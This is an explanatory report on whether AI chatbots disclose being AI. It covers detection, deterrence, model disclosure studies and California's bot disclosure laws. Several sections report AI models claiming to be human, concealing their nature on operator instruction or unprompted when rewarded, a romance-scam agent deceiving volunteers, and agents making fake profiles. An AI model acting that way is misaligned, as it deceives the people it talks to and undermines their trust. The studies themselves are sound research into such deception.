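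A regulator or platform rarely has a human conversation to compare with the suspect one. When GPTZero judged conversations one at a time, its accuracy was 77.4%. If it were equally accurate on humans and bots, and 100 of 1,000 accounts were bots, it would flag 77 bots and about 200 people, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A platform could use such flags to decide which accounts to examine, but not to punish anyone automatically.

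Bots are easier to notice by voice, at least for people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified recorded dialogues correctly about 73% of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45% and the best of them reached 63%.

Social networks can also look at how an account behaves, such as when it posts and whom it follows. Those methods fail against sophisticated AI-run accounts, according to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), whose new detectors analyse what the accounts write and do better. *The Labeler as Mechanism Design* (astral100, 2026), a blog post about a bot-labelling service on the social network Bluesky, gives rough estimates that behaviour alone can catch over 90% of bots that post on a schedule, 70% of accounts that farm engagement and perhaps 10% of conversational agents. The service's only sanction is an advisory label that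 expires after seven days.

Weak detection can still deter operators, because the threshold for deterrence in the sales example was so low. If one customer in ten suspects a hidden bot, one in 50 of those complains, and one complaint in ten leads to a fine, the chance of punishment is 1 in 5,000, exactly the threshold. But if no complaint can be traced to an operator, the chance is zero, no matter how good detection is.

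### Who can be deterred

A firm that trades under its own name is the easiest to deter. An inspector can investigate it without a bot detector by calling its sales line, asking for its records or talking to former staff. The firm has assets and customers to lose, and may lose few sales by disclosing. It also has little reason to give up its bot, because at Tannenbaum's costs a disclosed bot saves $3.34 per conversation compared with human staff, far more than the $0.50 that hiding the bot earned in the sales example. Even a modest risk of a fine should persuade such firms to disclose, as long as regulators bring some cases.

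Rewards could also persuade operators to disclose their bots. astral100 suggests giving honestly declared bots badges and a place in curated feeds. Any customers or readers a bot gains this way would reduce its operator's incentive to hide it. Penalties and rewards can't directly stop a model from claiming to be human unprompted, but they give its operator a reason to test it before using it.

Firms that can close and reopen under another name are harder to deter. A call centre that sells leads to insurers might have few assets and close before a case reaches court. The insurer that buys the leads has a name and a reputation to protect, so a rule making it liable would restore much of the deterrent.

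Fines don't deter an operator whom nobody can identify or reach, but a platform can still remove the operator's accounts, and the operator must then pay to replace them. If a new account costs $2 and hiding the bot earns $0.50 per conversation, the operator recovers the $2 after four conversations. To make the scheme lose money, the platform would have to remove the average account before its fourth conversation or make new accounts more expensive.

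## Do AI models admit to being AI when asked?

An anonymous operator can ignore a fine, but it still needs an AI model, which it often rents from a provider that regulators can find. If the provider trains the model to answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether it is an AI, every bot that runs on the model will do so, even if its operator would prefer a lie. A tenant who asks the letting agency's "Anna" if she is a real person would get an honest answer. The European Commission reads Article 50(1) as requiring such answers, and legislators in California have proposed a similar duty.

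One truthful answer can expose a bot. In experiments by Jones and Bergen (2025), judges usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human when it played a character. If the model had always answered truthfully, a judge could have won any game by asking whether it was an AI.

Since November 2025, researchers have published at least five tests of whether AI models disclose that they are AI when asked. Most models did when they had no assigned role, but they disclosed it much less often when playing a role, and almost never when the operator's instructions forbade it.

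### Plain assistants and assigned roles

An operator controls a model mainly through the system prompt, standing instructions that the person talking to the model doesn't see. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of the question to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, under 35 system prompts. They ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 answers per model. When the prompt described only a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time, but EVI, from the voice company Hume, did so much less often. Adding a short character description with a name, sex and age cut the disclosure rate to under half for most models.

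Many businesses give their bots a role to play. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. Each model was asked four questions about its expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge. With no role, or the role of an AI assistant, the models mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. In the professional roles, they did so in 36.2% of answers overall, from 24.0% as the neurosurgeon to 60.1% as the financial adviser. One model playing the neurosurgeon described its medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations.

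Diep never asked the models whether they were AI, so his figures measure how often they disclose this without being asked directly. A model that always answers that question honestly could still have a low rate. But a patient who believes they are talking to a neurosurgeon has no reason to ask.

*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models with direct questions written by people. Its researchers surveyed 503 British adults, 62.6% of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. They also read 50 Reddit threads to find rarer cases such as scams. They turned these reports into short scenes and asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models in five languages.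 The system prompts gave each model a role but no instruction about whether to disclose that it was an AI.

The text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Across the whole test, the models claimed to be human in 35% of answers and were evasive in another 20%. Text models disclosed least often in the scenes where a hidden bot could do the most harm. Their disclosure rate was 17% in dating scenes and 23% in financial scams, compared with 40% in customer service and 61% as AI companions. One possible reason is that a dating match is normally a human character, whereas a companion is openly an AI.

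The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which disclosed most often, admitted to being AI only 40% of the time for the least effective wordings. Repeating a question made less difference. Mistral Large, which disclosed least often, gave the same kind of answer in all five runs in 87% of cases. Someone who doubts a denial may therefore learn more by rewording the question than by repeating it. However, the researchers ran each question separately, and a model may stick to its first answer within one conversation.

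### When the operator wants the bot to pass as human

A sentence in the system prompt is usually enough to stop a model from disclosing that it is AI. All six text models that Gausen and colleagues tested disclosed in under 1.5% of answers when the prompt told them to hide it. *RealityTest* repeated the test in English with the three best text models and the three best speech models. They disclosed in 75% to 91% of cases when given no role, 52% to 78% when given a role, and 3% to 27% when told to conceal that they were AI. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% to below 5%.

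Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions for a romance scam agent that had to pass as human. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each. Some questions were direct ("Are you a bot?") and others appealed to ethics. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

The researchers also tested the agent on 22 volunteers, who spent a week exchanging messages with it and with a trained human, believing that both were human. One volunteer grew suspicious because the agent's replies were so caring, and asked whether it was using AI to write them. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. By the end, the volunteers trusted the agent more than their human partners, and 46% installed an app that it recommended, compared with 18% for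 the human partners. The sample was small and came mostly from a university, and the human partners had far less practice than real scammers.

Three of these tests included GPT-4o, and how often it disclosed being an AI depended heavily on the set-up. It did so in 13% of answers when given a role in *RealityTest*, in under 1.5% when Gausen and colleagues told it to conceal that it was an AI, and never in the scam test. A provider that tests its model only as a plain assistant would therefore greatly overestimate how honest it will be once operators start using it.

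Some models also deny being AI without being told to. Wynne's 2026 paper *Is This a Bot?* tested eight flagship models as agents. All eight concealed that they were AI when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. Similar deception has occurred outside simulations. SAN's *What is 'Social Engineering?'* reports that some agents in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests made fake profiles and deceived real people without being explicitly told to.

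An honest operator can make models more likely to disclose that they are AI. When Diep added a sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, the disclosure rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The specific sentence did not work on every model, but 12 of the 16 improved by more than ten percentage points. Such a sentence does much less when the operator is dishonest. When Gausen and colleagues put a requirement to disclose in the same prompt as an instruction to conceal, the models disclosed less than 25% of the time.

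### Do newer models do better?

At the three largest American providers, later models disclosed more often than earlier ones in *RealityTest*. These are the rates for text models that had a role but no instruction to conceal:

| Provider | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12.6% | GPT-5.1: 85.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 12.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 30.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 51.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 66.0% |

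But newer models are not always more honest. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is older and smaller than Opus 4.6, disclosed that it was an AI 92% of the time, while the version of Mistral Large in the test, from December 2025, did so only 8% of the time. Among the 16 models Diep tested, the larger ones also did not consistently disclose more often than the smaller ones.

Newer models have improved much less at resisting an operator who wants them to lie. Opus 4.6 and all eight of Wynne's flagship models complied almost completely. The newest models in *RealityTest* date from the spring of 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

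### Why build disclosure into the model?

Gausen and colleagues argue that a model should disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks directly, however the operator has set it up. Other ways of marking a bot depend on more people. An operator can leave the label off a chat window, phone calls have nowhere to display one, and checking speech for a watermark during a live call is still difficult. A model's tendency to answer truthfully carries over to websites, apps and phone calls.

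Disclosing only when asked also lets people enjoy talking to an invented character. Gausen and colleagues distinguish what a system is from the role it plays. A companion bot can say yes when a user asks "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role, but it has to say no when asked "Are you human?"

Truthful answers could deter operators that no regulator is watching. In the sales example above, hiding a bot became unprofitable once more than 1 in 200 customers found out, so the firm would lose money if 1 in 100 asked and the model always told the truth. A scammer has no reputation to protect, but would still lose every victim who asked.

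A denial is stronger evidence that a sender is human when more bots would have admitted to being AI. Suppose 80 people and 20 bots write to someone, who asks each of them whether they are an AI. If operators have told all 20 bots to hide and the models disclose 5% of the time, one bot discloses and 19 of the 99 denials, or 19%, come from bots. The recipient has learned almost nothing. If 15 of the bots instead run on models that always answer truthfully and the other five deny being AI, only 5 of the 85 denials, or 6%, come from bots. The recipient has then exposed most of the bots, but may trust the remaining five more than before, as happened with the unlabelled accounts in the earlier example.

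Providers already have the methods to train a model this way, because they use them to stop models from producing harmful content. Gausen and colleagues describe several:

- A provider can reward truthful answers about identity during training, though a model may learn to repeat "As an AI" where nobody wants to hear it.
- It can write the duty into the principles that the model uses to criticise and correct its own answers.
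- It can train the model on prompts that try to make it lie, so that it learns to let operators change its tone or expertise but not its honesty about being an AI.
- It can run a filter that recognises the question and supplies the answer. A filter is quick to update, but an attacker may find ways to fool it or remove it.

A simpler idea is a fixed phrase that would make any AI system identify itself. Gausen and colleagues reject it because people would have to know the phrase, it would serve speakers of some languages better than others, and attackers would know which response to train away.

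### The shibboleth rule

Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), by a group of Stanford linguists, computer scientists, psychologists and a judge, would require any autonomous AI to identify itself when a person or another machine asks. As proof, the AI would have to produce a cryptographic token, a hard-to-forge piece of data that marks it as artificial and contains a product identifier. If the agent can learn and adapt, the token would also carry a fingerprint of the agent's ownership and training history.

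The group's main example was Google Duplex, an assistant that books appointments by phone and uses filler sounds such as "um". In tests by the New York Times in 2019, Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot.

The token adds little for a person who only wants to know whether the other side is a bot, because a plain "yes" is already believable. It does record who made the agent, which a regulator or a bank could use to trace responsibility. A platform could also ask for tokens automatically, but a scammer's bot could fail to produce one, just as a human would, so a missing token doesn't show whether the other side is a bot or a human.

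The group itself raised several problems. A human debt collector might pass as a bot to avoid blame, so the law would have to stop people from producing false tokens. An AI crisis counsellor might help people only if they believe it is human. It also isn't obvious who has to identify themselves when a human agent types brief notes and an AI turns them into fluent prose.

### What the providers' own rules require

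Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, mostly gives the model considerations to weigh and lists only a few things it should never do. But it sets a firm rule on this subject. The model must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. An operator could name the model Anna, but Anna could not claim to be human to a tenant who sincerely wanted to know.

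Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026. *RealityTest* collected its questions that April, and Claude Opus 4.6 still denied being an AI or dodged the question more than 95% of the time when the prompt told it to conceal this. So a published rule does not guarantee the behaviour. The word "sincerely" may be part of the problem, because a model told to play a character has to guess whether the question is part of the story.

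OpenAI also places duties on its customers. Its *Service Terms* require those who generate speech with its Prompt-to-Voice tool to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* forbids people to use the agent to mislead others, for example by impersonating a person or an organisation without consent. Such terms let OpenAI close an account, but unlike a model that always told the truth, they rely on the operator to obey or on OpenAI to notice a breach.

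### Ways around it

An operator who can change a model can remove its built-in honesty. Gausen and colleagues write that an operator cannot remove disclosure on its own, but this is true only while the provider runs the model. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately can remove its filter as easily as its notice, or retrain the model to deny being an AI. Some deceivers will do this, and a rule for hosted models would push more of them to do it. Yet many criminals seem to prefer hosted models for now. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

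A rule that AI models must admit to being AI needs an exception for fiction, which deceivers can abuse. A novelist may want a character who insists that he is human, and a murder mystery player doesn't want the characters to say they are AI. But a scammer can describe a fraud as a game in the system prompt, and the model can't tell whether the user has agreed to play. Diep found that telling the model it was role-playing a neurosurgeon lowered disclosure from 22.7% to 12.4%. It would be safer to let only the user set up the fiction, because an operator can't agree to deception on the user's behalf. This would suit companion apps and games, where the user knows from the start that the character is an AI.

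A truthful answer also helps only people who ask. Participants in *RealityTest* were explicitly told to find out whether they were talking to an AI, but only 31% of their replies asked directly. Another 18% asked personal questions such as "Are you married?", 11% asked for something a bot might not manage, such as a video call, and 3% tried to trick the model into revealing itself. The remaining 37% did not probe at all. People asked directly less often in dating scenes, probably because the question would offend a real match. Fewer people would ask in everyday life, where nobody prompts them. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, but by then they had spent a week trusting it.

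Providers could extend the duty to disclose to indirect questions, but it is hard to say where it should stop. Breaking character whenever someone asks about the model's weekend would be useful on a dating site but tiresome in a game. When people asked personal questions in social media scenes, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI 61% of the time, while Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Gausen and colleagues suggest public campaigns that encourage people to ask whether they are talking to an AI. A notice at the start of the conversation would also reach people who never ask, but it again relies on the operator.

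Finally, a deceiver can use software or a person to remove an honest answer before the victim sees it. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly copied a victim's messages into ChatGPT and pasted the replies back. The model is then talking to a scammer who already knows it is an AI, so it has nothing to disclose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, using both hand-typed ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the accounts. A model that admitted to being an AI when asked could have hampered the chatbot, but not the workers who typed prompts by hand.

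However, relaying messages by hand takes labour, which limits how many people a scam can reach. About 87% of the staff in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied did the early conversational work, which a model could take over. Their interviewees said the main obstacle to automating it was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access from a provider. As the price of that access falls, scammers will have more reason to let models talk to victims directly, and a model that admitted to being an AI when a victim asked would then be a bigger problem for them.

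## What has California's bot disclosure law achieved?

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019, seven years before Article 50 of the EU AI Act. It applies only to people who run bots and use them to deceive someone about a sale or a vote. As of early December 2026, no public prosecutor seems to have brought a case under it.

### From platforms to operators

State senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill in February 2018, when American politicians were worried about Russian bots in the 2016 presidential election. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019), a law review article, cites research finding that pro-Trump Twitter bots were four times as active as pro-Clinton ones during the first debate, and five times as active by election day. Hertzberg also complained that bots had flooded him with attacks on one of his proposals, though Techdirt's *California's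 War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* noted that he didn't explain how he had distinguished the bots from angry people.

Early drafts of the bill would have required large platforms to let users report suspected bots and to investigate those reports. The version the state Senate passed also covered misleading bots of every kind. The Assembly then narrowed the bill to sales and elections. When both houses passed it in August 2018, it no longer placed these duties on platforms, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) expressly exempts companies that provide online platforms, web hosting or internet access.

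The final text still defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million American visitors a month for most of the past year. But the term appears only in the exemption for service providers, so the law also covers bots on smaller sites.

The drafts would have required platforms to judge accounts from users' complaints, and platforms would sometimes have mistaken people for bots. The final law relies instead on the operator, who at least knows whether an account is a bot.

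### What a prosecutor has to prove

SB 1001 counts an online account as a bot if it runs automatically and everything it does or posts, or nearly everything, is "not the result of a person". An operator breaks the law only by doing all of the following:

- using a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California
- intending to mislead that person about the bot being artificial
- doing so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication
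- aiming to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The law therefore applies only to operators who intend both to pass a bot off as human and to deceive people about the content of its messages.

Suppose a mattress shop has a chatbot called Mia on its website, and an unknown operator runs a social media account in the name of an invented nurse who opposes a ballot measure on hospital funding. This is what a prosecutor would need in each case:

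| What to prove | Mia | The invented nurse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the account | The shop's name is on the website | Only the platform may have any clues |
| That it is a bot | The shop's software contract shows this | Someone may write many of the posts by hand |
| Intent to mislead about being artificial | The shop told Mia to deny being software | The profile has a human name, photo and career |
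| Intent to deceive about the content | Mia claims to have slept on the mattress for years | The nurse describes patients who don't exist |
| Purpose | Selling a mattress | Influencing the vote, if the posts are about the measure |

If Mia gives accurate prices and delivery dates, the shop probably hasn't broken the law, even if every customer thinks Mia is a person. A shop that mentions the bot only in its terms of use may just be careless, and the law requires intent. It's also unclear whether an operator is liable when a model claims to be human without being told to. The law might not cover the nurse's posts either if they only give opinions, or if they complain about hospitals without mentioning the measure.

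Lawyers have nevertheless told firms to assume that the law covers more than this. Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that people have generally read the part about sales to include any customer service bot. A firm that follows this advice will disclose that Mia is a bot whether or not she deceives anyone about mattresses.

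An operator isn't liable under SB 1001 if it discloses the bot in a notice that is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Epiq's *California Online Bot Law* suggests that a simple disclaimer at the bottom of a post should be enough. If a shop's labelled bot lied about a mattress, the shop wouldn't be breaking SB 1001, but it would be liable under ordinary advertising law, because the duties in SB 1001 add to those in other laws.

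Two of the law's definitions could matter in court. "Online" means appearing on a public website or app, so a bot that phones people probably falls outside the law. California has a separate rule for automatic dialling machines that play recorded messages. It requires a natural voice to introduce the call first and disclose any artificial voice in the recording. The bot law also counts companies as persons. Read literally, it might not treat a company's bot as a bot, because the bot's posts are the result of a "person". A court would probably reject a reading that exempts every company, but none seems to have had to decide.

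### More than seven years without a known penalty

SB 1001 does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. Public prosecutors can enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens cannot sue under SB 1001 itself, as Epiq explains. Customers who have lost money can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only to recover that money or stop the practice.

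The closest thing to a test of the law came from customers of Noom, a weight-loss app. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2020), ten of them alleged that Noom had sold cheap two-week trials and then charged up to $199 for months of membership. Noom had told customers they could cancel by telling their "coach". According to the plaintiffs, the coach was a bot at the outset, and many customers didn't realise they had one. They argued that this broke SB 1001 and several consumer laws. If they were right, hiding the bot made the membership harder to leave as well as making the service look better.

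The plaintiffs later made the bot claim a separate count, one of 279 in their third amended complaint. Noom asked the court to dismiss them all. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2021), it denied deceiving anyone and argued that none of the plaintiffs' own experiences supported the allegation about bot coaches. In August 2021, Judge Lorna Schofield dismissed part of the California claims and left 274 counts standing, according to Lee (2021), who covered the hearing. It is unclear whether the bot count survived.

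Noom agreed to pay $62 million in February 2022, so the case ended without a verdict on the coaches. Matosian and Groves (2022), in *Noom Settlement Showcases Potential Pitfalls on Auto Renewals*, describe it as a dispute about deceptive enrolment. The automatic renewals would have been a serious problem for Noom even if every coach had been human, so the settlement doesn't show how much a hidden bot costs a firm.

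The lack of public cases is weak evidence about how many firms comply. Firms may be obeying the law, or settling quietly after a warning letter. Prosecutors may be unable to find the operators who break it, or may prefer to bring ordinary deception cases, where they must prove that the seller lied but not that a bot told the lie.

The history of SB 1001 is stronger evidence about deterrence. In the sales example above, a firm that gained 50 cents per hidden call would stop if it expected a $2,500 fine for more than 1 in 5,000 of those calls. But an operator who looks up the law's history has little reason to expect any fine.

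Nobody seems to have measured compliance either. A researcher would first have to find the hidden bots and then work out what their operators intended. Even basic counts of bots vary widely. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a later California bill, cites estimates that bots made up between 25% and 68% of Twitter accounts in 2022. It also cites a 2024 study in which researchers easily created AI-run accounts that the major platforms neither detected nor removed. Bots could still go undisclosed five years after the law took effect, but these findings don't show whether there would have been more hidden bots without it.

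### Does the law fit the problem?

The most common criticism is that malicious operators won't disclose their bots. The committee conceded when it considered the later bill that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot". It argued that notices from bots that do disclose would still teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. That could happen, but people who get used to notices might also trust a message without one, as in the hundred-account example. The committee cited no evidence on which effect is larger.

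Lamo and Calo have a different objection, based on the US Constitution's protection of free speech. When the government requires speakers to disclose something, it must show that the rule serves an important aim and fits that aim closely. Courts accept many disclosure rules for advertising, which aim to stop sellers from deceiving buyers, and some for elections. A rule covering every bot would probably be harder to justify.

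Some bots can do harmless or useful work only if people don't know they are bots. The political scientist Kevin Munger ran Twitter bots that posed as black or white men and rebuked users for racist abuse. Rebukes worked best when they seemed to come from white men with many followers. Munger couldn't have run the experiment with labelled bots. Most of Lamo and Calo's criticism on this point applies to a blanket disclosure rule, and the Assembly's amendments largely addressed it in California. Munger's bots didn't sell anything or seek votes, so SB 1001 doesn't cover them.

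The narrower law still doesn't address much of the harm that prompted it. Political bots often have influence because there are so many of them. Ten thousand bots can make a candidate look popular by following the candidate's account, push a topic onto a trending list, or bury an opponent's hashtag under nonsense. Someone who looks at the follower count won't open ten thousand profiles to check for labels. Labels would help here only if platforms excluded labelled bots from their counts, which SB 1001 doesn't require.

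Narrowing the law also created a legal problem. The government can often regulate how people speak, for example by limiting the volume of a concert, as long as the rule doesn't depend on what they talk about. SB 1001 singles out sales and elections, so California would have to defend it as compelled speech. Lamo and Calo still think legislators should target particular harms one at a time, and suggest starting with commercial bots, for which the legal test is easier to meet. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on SB 1001, similarly recommends widening the commercial part so that the law no longer appears to single out political speech.

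### Proving that you are not a bot

Enforcement could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. In Lamo and Calo's example, an anonymous Twitter account keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician who is up for re-election. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. To find out, the prosecutor has to make Twitter reveal who runs the account. If it is a person, they have lost their anonymity to the prosecutor despite breaking no law.

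American courts have long protected anonymous political speech. The Supreme Court struck down a local ban on anonymous handbills in 1960 and an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. Courts have still allowed some disclosure rules, especially in elections. SB 1001 gives people accused of being bots no way to prove they are human without revealing their identity.

When Lamo and Calo wrote, a person accused of being a bot could usually clear their name by holding a conversation, because chatbots were still poor at it. As they expected, chatbots have improved. In the experiments described earlier, judges who chatted with a person and an AI model often picked the model as the human. Talking is now less likely to clear an accused person, so the objection is stronger than it was in 2019.

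Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Techdirt he feared that enforcement might require even more surveillance. He said that to recognise bots, governments would need to know where, when and how people made every post, which would end anonymous speech online. A prosecutor investigating one suspect account would need much less information, but still more than the owner may want to reveal.

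No prosecutor seems to have unmasked anyone under SB 1001, but that is little reassurance if none has enforced it. The risk also depends on who is behind the suspected bot. A mattress shop doesn't need to be unmasked because its name is on its website, but unmasking an account suspected of being a bot posing as a nurse could expose a real nurse with an unusual writing style.

Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or another trusted third party could confirm that an account belongs to a human without passing on the person's name, and that the law could punish people who falsely report someone as a bot to silence them. They also warn that labeling all bots would make it easy to block them as a group, both for platforms and for foreign governments that dislike what the bots publish.

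### What can be said for the law

Supporters of a disclosure law can reply that it can be useful even if it doesn't catch scammers, because it can establish a norm that firms tell customers when they are dealing with software. Law firms' advice to disclose all customer service bots is some evidence that SB 1001 has done this, since their clients would otherwise have had less reason to ask about disclosure. By 2025 the Assembly committee described openness as the industry standard for AI models and customer service bots. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to California, because global firms also have to consider other laws and some customers don't mind dealing with a bot.

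The norm also has limits among legitimate firms. In 2024, WIRED tested a customer service bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. Its instructions told it to disclose that it was an AI, but the tester easily persuaded it to promise that the patient would never know.

Another reply is that the law gives prosecutors an extra charge once they have found a deceiver. The charge adds little in sales cases, because a prosecutor must prove that the operator knowingly deceived a customer to sell something, which California's other consumer laws already forbid. It could matter more in elections, because consumer law doesn't cover lies told to win votes. But in election cases the operator is hardest to find and the free speech objections are strongest.

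### AB 410: disclose first and answer truthfully

In 2025, Assembly member Lori Wilson proposed replacing the intent test. Her bill, AB 410, would have required anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure that it discloses that it is a bot when it first communicates with someone, answers truthfully if asked whether it is a bot or a human, and does not try to mislead people about its identity. The duty would have applied whatever the bot's purpose, from customer service to social media chat.

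To make the case against the mattress shop, a prosecutor would then have needed only a transcript in which Mia failed to say she was a bot. The prosecutor would not have had to show what the shop intended or whether Mia lied about mattresses. The invented nurse's account would also have broken the law, whatever it posted about, but the prosecutor would still have had to find out who ran it.

The committee's amendments limited the bill to bots that a reasonable person could take for a human, which left out cartoon characters in video games. The bill had already replaced "person" with "human being" in the definition of a bot, which would have stopped a company from claiming that its bot's posts came from a person. The attorney general and local government lawyers could have sued for $1,000 per violation. But the amendments also exempted bots that work under some human oversight, and an operator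 might claim that exemption because an employee glanced at a few chats a day.

Free speech groups preferred the old law's focus on deception. EFF argued that a rule for all bots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. Oakland Privacy, another campaign group, worried about whistleblowers who might one day use bots to publish anonymously. It also cited a member's bot that tweeted whenever a local council in the San Francisco Bay Area planned to discuss surveillance technology. The bot never hid what it was, and the group saw no reason to treat it like a scam.

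The committee answered that an AI model's output has a weaker link to human speech than a script that someone wrote line by line. It relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. She suggested that the constitutional protection of an automated decision may weaken as the technology moves further from a human choice. The committee admitted that the law on this is still developing, and that some bots may follow one person's message so closely that a disclosure rule would affect that person's rights.

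California did not enact AB 410 in 2025, and there is no sign that it has become law since. The state still has no general requirement that bots answer truthfully when asked what they are.

### SB 243 and the companion chatbots

In October 2025, California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it isn't. This requirement applies regardless of the operator's intentions or the subject of the conversation.

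The law also lets injured users sue, so enforcement no longer depends on prosecutors. Users can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order to stop the practice, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. According to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), no earlier state AI law gave private citizens a right to sue.

The three measures compare as follows:

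| | SB 1001 | AB 410 (not enacted) | SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bots covered | Those used to sell or to influence votes | Autonomous bots that could pass for human | Companion chatbots |
| Proof of intent to deceive | Required | Not required for the opening notice | Not required |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, through the Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and local public lawyers | Injured users |
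| Amount per violation | Up to $2,500 | $1,000 | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater |

However, SB 243 covers only a small group of bots. It excludes customer service bots, video game features and voice assistants, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. The firms it covers offer companion chatbots to the public, so users and courts can usually find them, which makes the law much easier to enforce than SB 1001.

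Other recent California laws cover particular kinds of content. A 2024 law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients unless a licensed health professional has reviewed them, and the AI Transparency Act requires some makers of generative AI to help people recognise synthetic media. Neither changed the test in SB 1001, so a prosecutor who found the operator of the invented nurse today would still have to prove both kinds of intent.

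## What happened when advertisers had to label their email?

Twenty years before SB 1001, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1676* (1998) required advertisers to label unsolicited advertisements they emailed to Californians. The subject line had to begin with "ADV:", or with "ADV:ADLT" if only adults could buy the product. Recipients could then delete these emails unread. By 2004, 19 other states had passed label laws for some kinds of commercial email.

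These laws are the closest historical test of a self-identification rule aimed at people who deceive. Much spam advertised frauds, and fraudsters who labelled their email would have lost readers, just as scammers would lose victims by disclosing that they use bots.

The federal CAN-SPAM Act overrode the state label laws when it took effect on 1 January 2004. Some members of Congress had wanted a national "ADV" label, but marketers opposed it. Congress instead told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to plan such a label or explain why it advised against one.

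### How the FTC investigated

The FTC published *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* in June 2005. For the report, staff interviewed 30 people from 19 organisations, including marketers, consumer groups and engineers, and contacted the attorney general's office in all 20 states. The agency also legally required nine mail services, which together held over 60% of consumer email accounts, to hand over data about spam and their defences against it.

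Of the 47 industry comments that the FTC received, 40 opposed labels, while more than half of the 57 comments from individuals favoured them. The marketers had an interest in the outcome because their own mail would have carried the label.

### Few senders used the label

The FTC found no study of how well the state laws had worked. Its main figure came from its own research. *False Claims in Spam* (2003) found an "ADV" label on only 2% of about 1,000 messages. The public had forwarded about 450 of them, another 450 had arrived at addresses that staff had planted on websites and in chat rooms, and 100 came from FTC employees' inboxes. Two-thirds of the messages showed signs of falsity in the sender line, subject line or text, so many of the senders were probably already lying about something else.

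The 2% figure isn't a compliance rate, because most states had no label law at the time. The FTC counted five that did. It left out California, dating that state's label requirement to 2003, but Internet News' *Calif. Court Slams Spammers* reported that a 1998 California law requiring a label had been in force since January 1999. With California included, roughly one in six Americans lived in states with label laws. If senders had labelled only the messages that went to those states, full compliance would have put the label on about 17% of the sample, so 2% would mean that about one in eight required labels appeared. But an email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a careful sender would have had to label everything, and by that standard compliance was even lower.

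Mail services could have distorted the figure by removing labelled messages before anyone saw them, but few seem to have done so. AOL and EarthLink didn't filter on the label, and United Online was the only service that definitely told the FTC it did. The label would therefore rarely have kept spam out of an inbox, yet spammers still left it off. The limited filtering also means that nobody tested the label on a large scale as its supporters intended, with mail services sorting messages by it.

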